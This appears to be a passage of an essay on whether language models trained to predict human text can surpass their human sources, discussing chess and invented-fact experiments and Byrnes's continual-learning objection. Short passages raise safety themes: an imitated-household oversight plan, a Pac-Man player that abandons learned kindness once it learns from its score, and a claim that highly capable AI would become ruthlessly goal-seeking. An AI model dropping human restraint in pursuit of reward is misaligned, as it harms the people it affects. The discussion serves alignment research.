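Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky, agreeing that the task doesn't stop at human level but saying he thought some of the reasoning was confused or wrong. Brains also predict what their senses will report, and nobody does that perfectly either. To find the Higgs particle, for example, physicists had to predict the output of very complicated detectors. Kulveit argued that without limits on time or computing power, the model's task and the brain's both amount to understanding everything that anyone could understand, so neither is harder. His *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) also treats language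 models as predictive minds, which differ from brains mainly in lacking a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

More importantly, Kulveit argues that the difficulty of a task reveals little about what a system will learn from it. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make people good at it. A model has limited computation, so it should use it where it reduces the loss most. If a woman always forgets to carry the one when she adds, the model may need the least computation to predict her sums if it adds the way she does. Trying to predict her random slips would reduce the loss too little to justify the computation.

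Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the view that training on human text couldn't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. That part of his argument seems sound. But a later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the title is a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about what they train on.

Christiano illustrated the gap with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random, and it would be odd to say that such a player had done a hard task.

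Christiano agreed that a good enough predictor would be much smarter than a person. He was more interested in whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people say, or *via* predicting it. For example, someone who wants to know how a news story will turn out can ask the model directly, or have it predict what a person would say while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying how people reason. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, with the direct one able to use what the model has learned about news stories that people don't know. He expected AI to transform the world long before models came close to perfect prediction, so the answer would have to come from experiments.

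The source of a model's ability matters for the safety of imitation. A model that works mainly by copying human steps has reasoning that people can follow, and it may keep some human restraint. Both are unlikely if most of its ability comes from whatever it worked out in order to predict people.

### Beating the players who supplied the games

Another commenter asked what would happen if an advanced GPT learned chess only from human games. He expected it to play brilliant human chess but lose badly to Stockfish, a leading chess program that doesn't have to play like a person.

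Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a small version of this experiment in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter language models to predict the next character in records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models were never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

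The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score about 93% against the weaker player. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

The models outplayed their sources only at low *temperatures*. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

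Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose three players choose between a good move and a bad one, and each is independently right 70% of the time. At temperature 1, a model that learned from all three in effect picks one player's answer at random, so it is also right 70% of the time. Near temperature 0, it gives the majority's answer, which is right 78.4% of the time, since all three players are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With eleven such players, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that at temperature 1 an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator if all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation.

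A low temperature can help even a model that copies one person, if her mistakes are random. If she plays the best move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise, the best move is still the most likely, so the model plays it every time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share, which may be why the third model failed to improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger group. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

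Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments. The model was still slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest level, which is consistent with the commenter's prediction. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they removed errors, and they have no evidence that the method leads to solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

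Low temperature has a mixed effect on safety. It prevents a disaster that the model would otherwise cause one time in a million, because some other action is always likelier. Christiano's argument that a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do still holds, since lowering the temperature adds no new actions. But if 60% of people would make the same bad choice, the model makes it every time.

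### Combining what different people know

People also know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied how a model can benefit from this. They created a large collection of facts about invented people and places, so that no language model could already have been trained on them. They then generated paragraphs about these facts from simulated experts, each with its own knowledge and false beliefs, and trained small language models on the paragraphs.

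| What each expert knew | What the model had to answer | The model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the facts, with independent errors | Single facts | Over 80%, with 100 experts |
| 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain fields | Single facts | Nearly 100%, with enough experts |
| One field | Questions that combine facts from two fields | 34%, or over 60% with written reasoning |

In the first case, the correct answer gets only about a fifth of the votes, but it wins because the other votes are split among many wrong answers. As with chess, this works only at a low temperature.

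The second case relies on experts writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right half the time on an even mixture of the two subjects. If each also writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the text exactly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The model beats both experts even at temperature 1, because they no longer write equal shares of the text on each subject.

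In the third case, no single expert could answer the questions. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born. A shortcut based on which answers are common gets 20% right. The model's score rose steadily to 34% as the researchers added examples of two-step questions that single experts could answer. Writing out the intermediate fact raised the score above 60%, since each step then needed only one expert's knowledge.

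These results suggest that a base model can contain more knowledge than any one of the people who wrote its training data, and can sometimes combine what they knew. That slightly weakens Cohen and Hutter's point that a novelist doesn't know how to take over the world, because the model may add things the novelist never knew. But recombining facts falls short of inventing a new idea, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

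### Learning that takes months

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation leaves out the way people learn over months and years. His example in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error. As it plays, it keeps changing its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the program's moves while the program improves over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. The program would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, but Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to go far beyond the play it was trained on.

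An ideal predictor that considers every program would keep improving, because one of those programs is the learner being imitated, including its learning rule, but a real transformer can only do what its frozen weights allow. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to run them. A language model may be able to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how the person changes over that month well enough to follow them through years of building a new field.

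Byrnes also gives the example of a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, but whose context window (the text it can take into account at once) holds several textbooks on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices, and it has a fixed number of layers in which to do both each time it produces a token. A student with the same books would learn as she read, so a page she couldn't understand in the first week might be clear by the tenth. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the textbooks however many notes it wrote.

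One commenter disagreed about the notes. They argued that if the model works out what a matrix is and writes down a clear explanation, its early layers can process that explanation next time, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. They added that reward training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that the notes just make the textbook longer.

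The commenter seems right that written notes remove any strict limit on the number of steps. Byrnes accepts this in principle, since a model could follow the steps of any program on paper without understanding it. They disagree about how much understanding a model can pass from one step to the next in a few sentences, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

Some researchers have trained networks on records of another system learning, hoping the networks would learn how to learn. A commenter cited a graph in which such a network appeared to do better than its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the network had been trained on the teacher's later, better play, which the graph did not show, so it might have learned how to play rather than how to learn. The commenter conceded having misread the graph. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate 50 rounds of a standard method for choosing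 among slot machines, and it kept learning successfully up to round 100. This counts against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim, but the slot-machine method mainly keeps track of averages, whereas Byrnes is concerned with learning in which each new idea builds on earlier ones.

In a separate online discussion, Byrnes proposed a clearer test. Engineers would train the AlphaZero program to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train a transformer on the full record of its improvement. They would then see whether the transformer could reach 3500 with its weights fixed. Byrnes was confident it couldn't. The other participant thought a future imitator could, if it played about as many games as AlphaZero would need.

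### What continual learning would do to the safety argument

Byrnes's objection raises a problem for Cohen's plan to run many imitated households, because Cohen would freeze the learned policy before deploying it. Cohen's ideal learner could have found a policy that includes the household's ability to learn. But if Byrnes is right, a practical version would be limited to roughly what the household knew when the recordings ended, even though the copies might have to monitor the world for years.

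Developers could instead keep updating the weights, for example by retraining a model on what it has worked out. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but the new ability would then come from the retraining procedure and not from imitation. In the same online discussion, he described a Pac-Man player that starts by copying people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then learns from its score.

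Byrnes expects more capable systems to be worse in this respect. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) compares the safety of brain-like AI more to that of MuZero, a game-playing system that learns from rewards, than to that of language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) makes the more extreme claim that any system able to produce what human civilization has produced would either need ruthless goal-seeking from the start or develop it along the way. This claim goes well beyond the argument about frozen weights, which shows at most that the learning has to happen by some means other than imitation.

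Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it will be easier to solve than it looks. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers mostly treat continual learning as managing the model's context. Byrnes considers that approach inadequate.

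### Separating prediction from reward

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Systems first trained on human text can therefore do things no person has done. But these systems also train on rewards, so we can't tell from the proofs alone how much of the ability came from prediction. In 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic", because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

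Mathematics is an especially hard case to interpret, because a computer can check a proof without a person's help. When a commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* pointed to a promising new system for mathematics, Byrnes noted that it relied on the proof checker Lean to identify valid proofs. Byrnes had also cited mathematicians who thought language models weren't producing useful new concepts. He wrote that in March 2026, before many of the year's biggest results, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

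The experiments with chess and invented facts better separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because their models learned only by prediction. The models exceeded their sources by removing errors and combining knowledge, a much smaller achievement than proving a famous conjecture. But they were tiny by current standards, so their limits may not apply to larger models.

A more direct test would be to let a large base model attempt a hard problem many times and have a computer check every attempt. If the model finds a proof once in a million attempts, learning to predict was enough to make the proof possible, and reward training only has to make it reliable. If the model never succeeds in any practical number of attempts, reward training probably accounts for more of a trained model's ability to solve the problem. Even in the first case, the base model couldn't have identified which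 attempt was correct.
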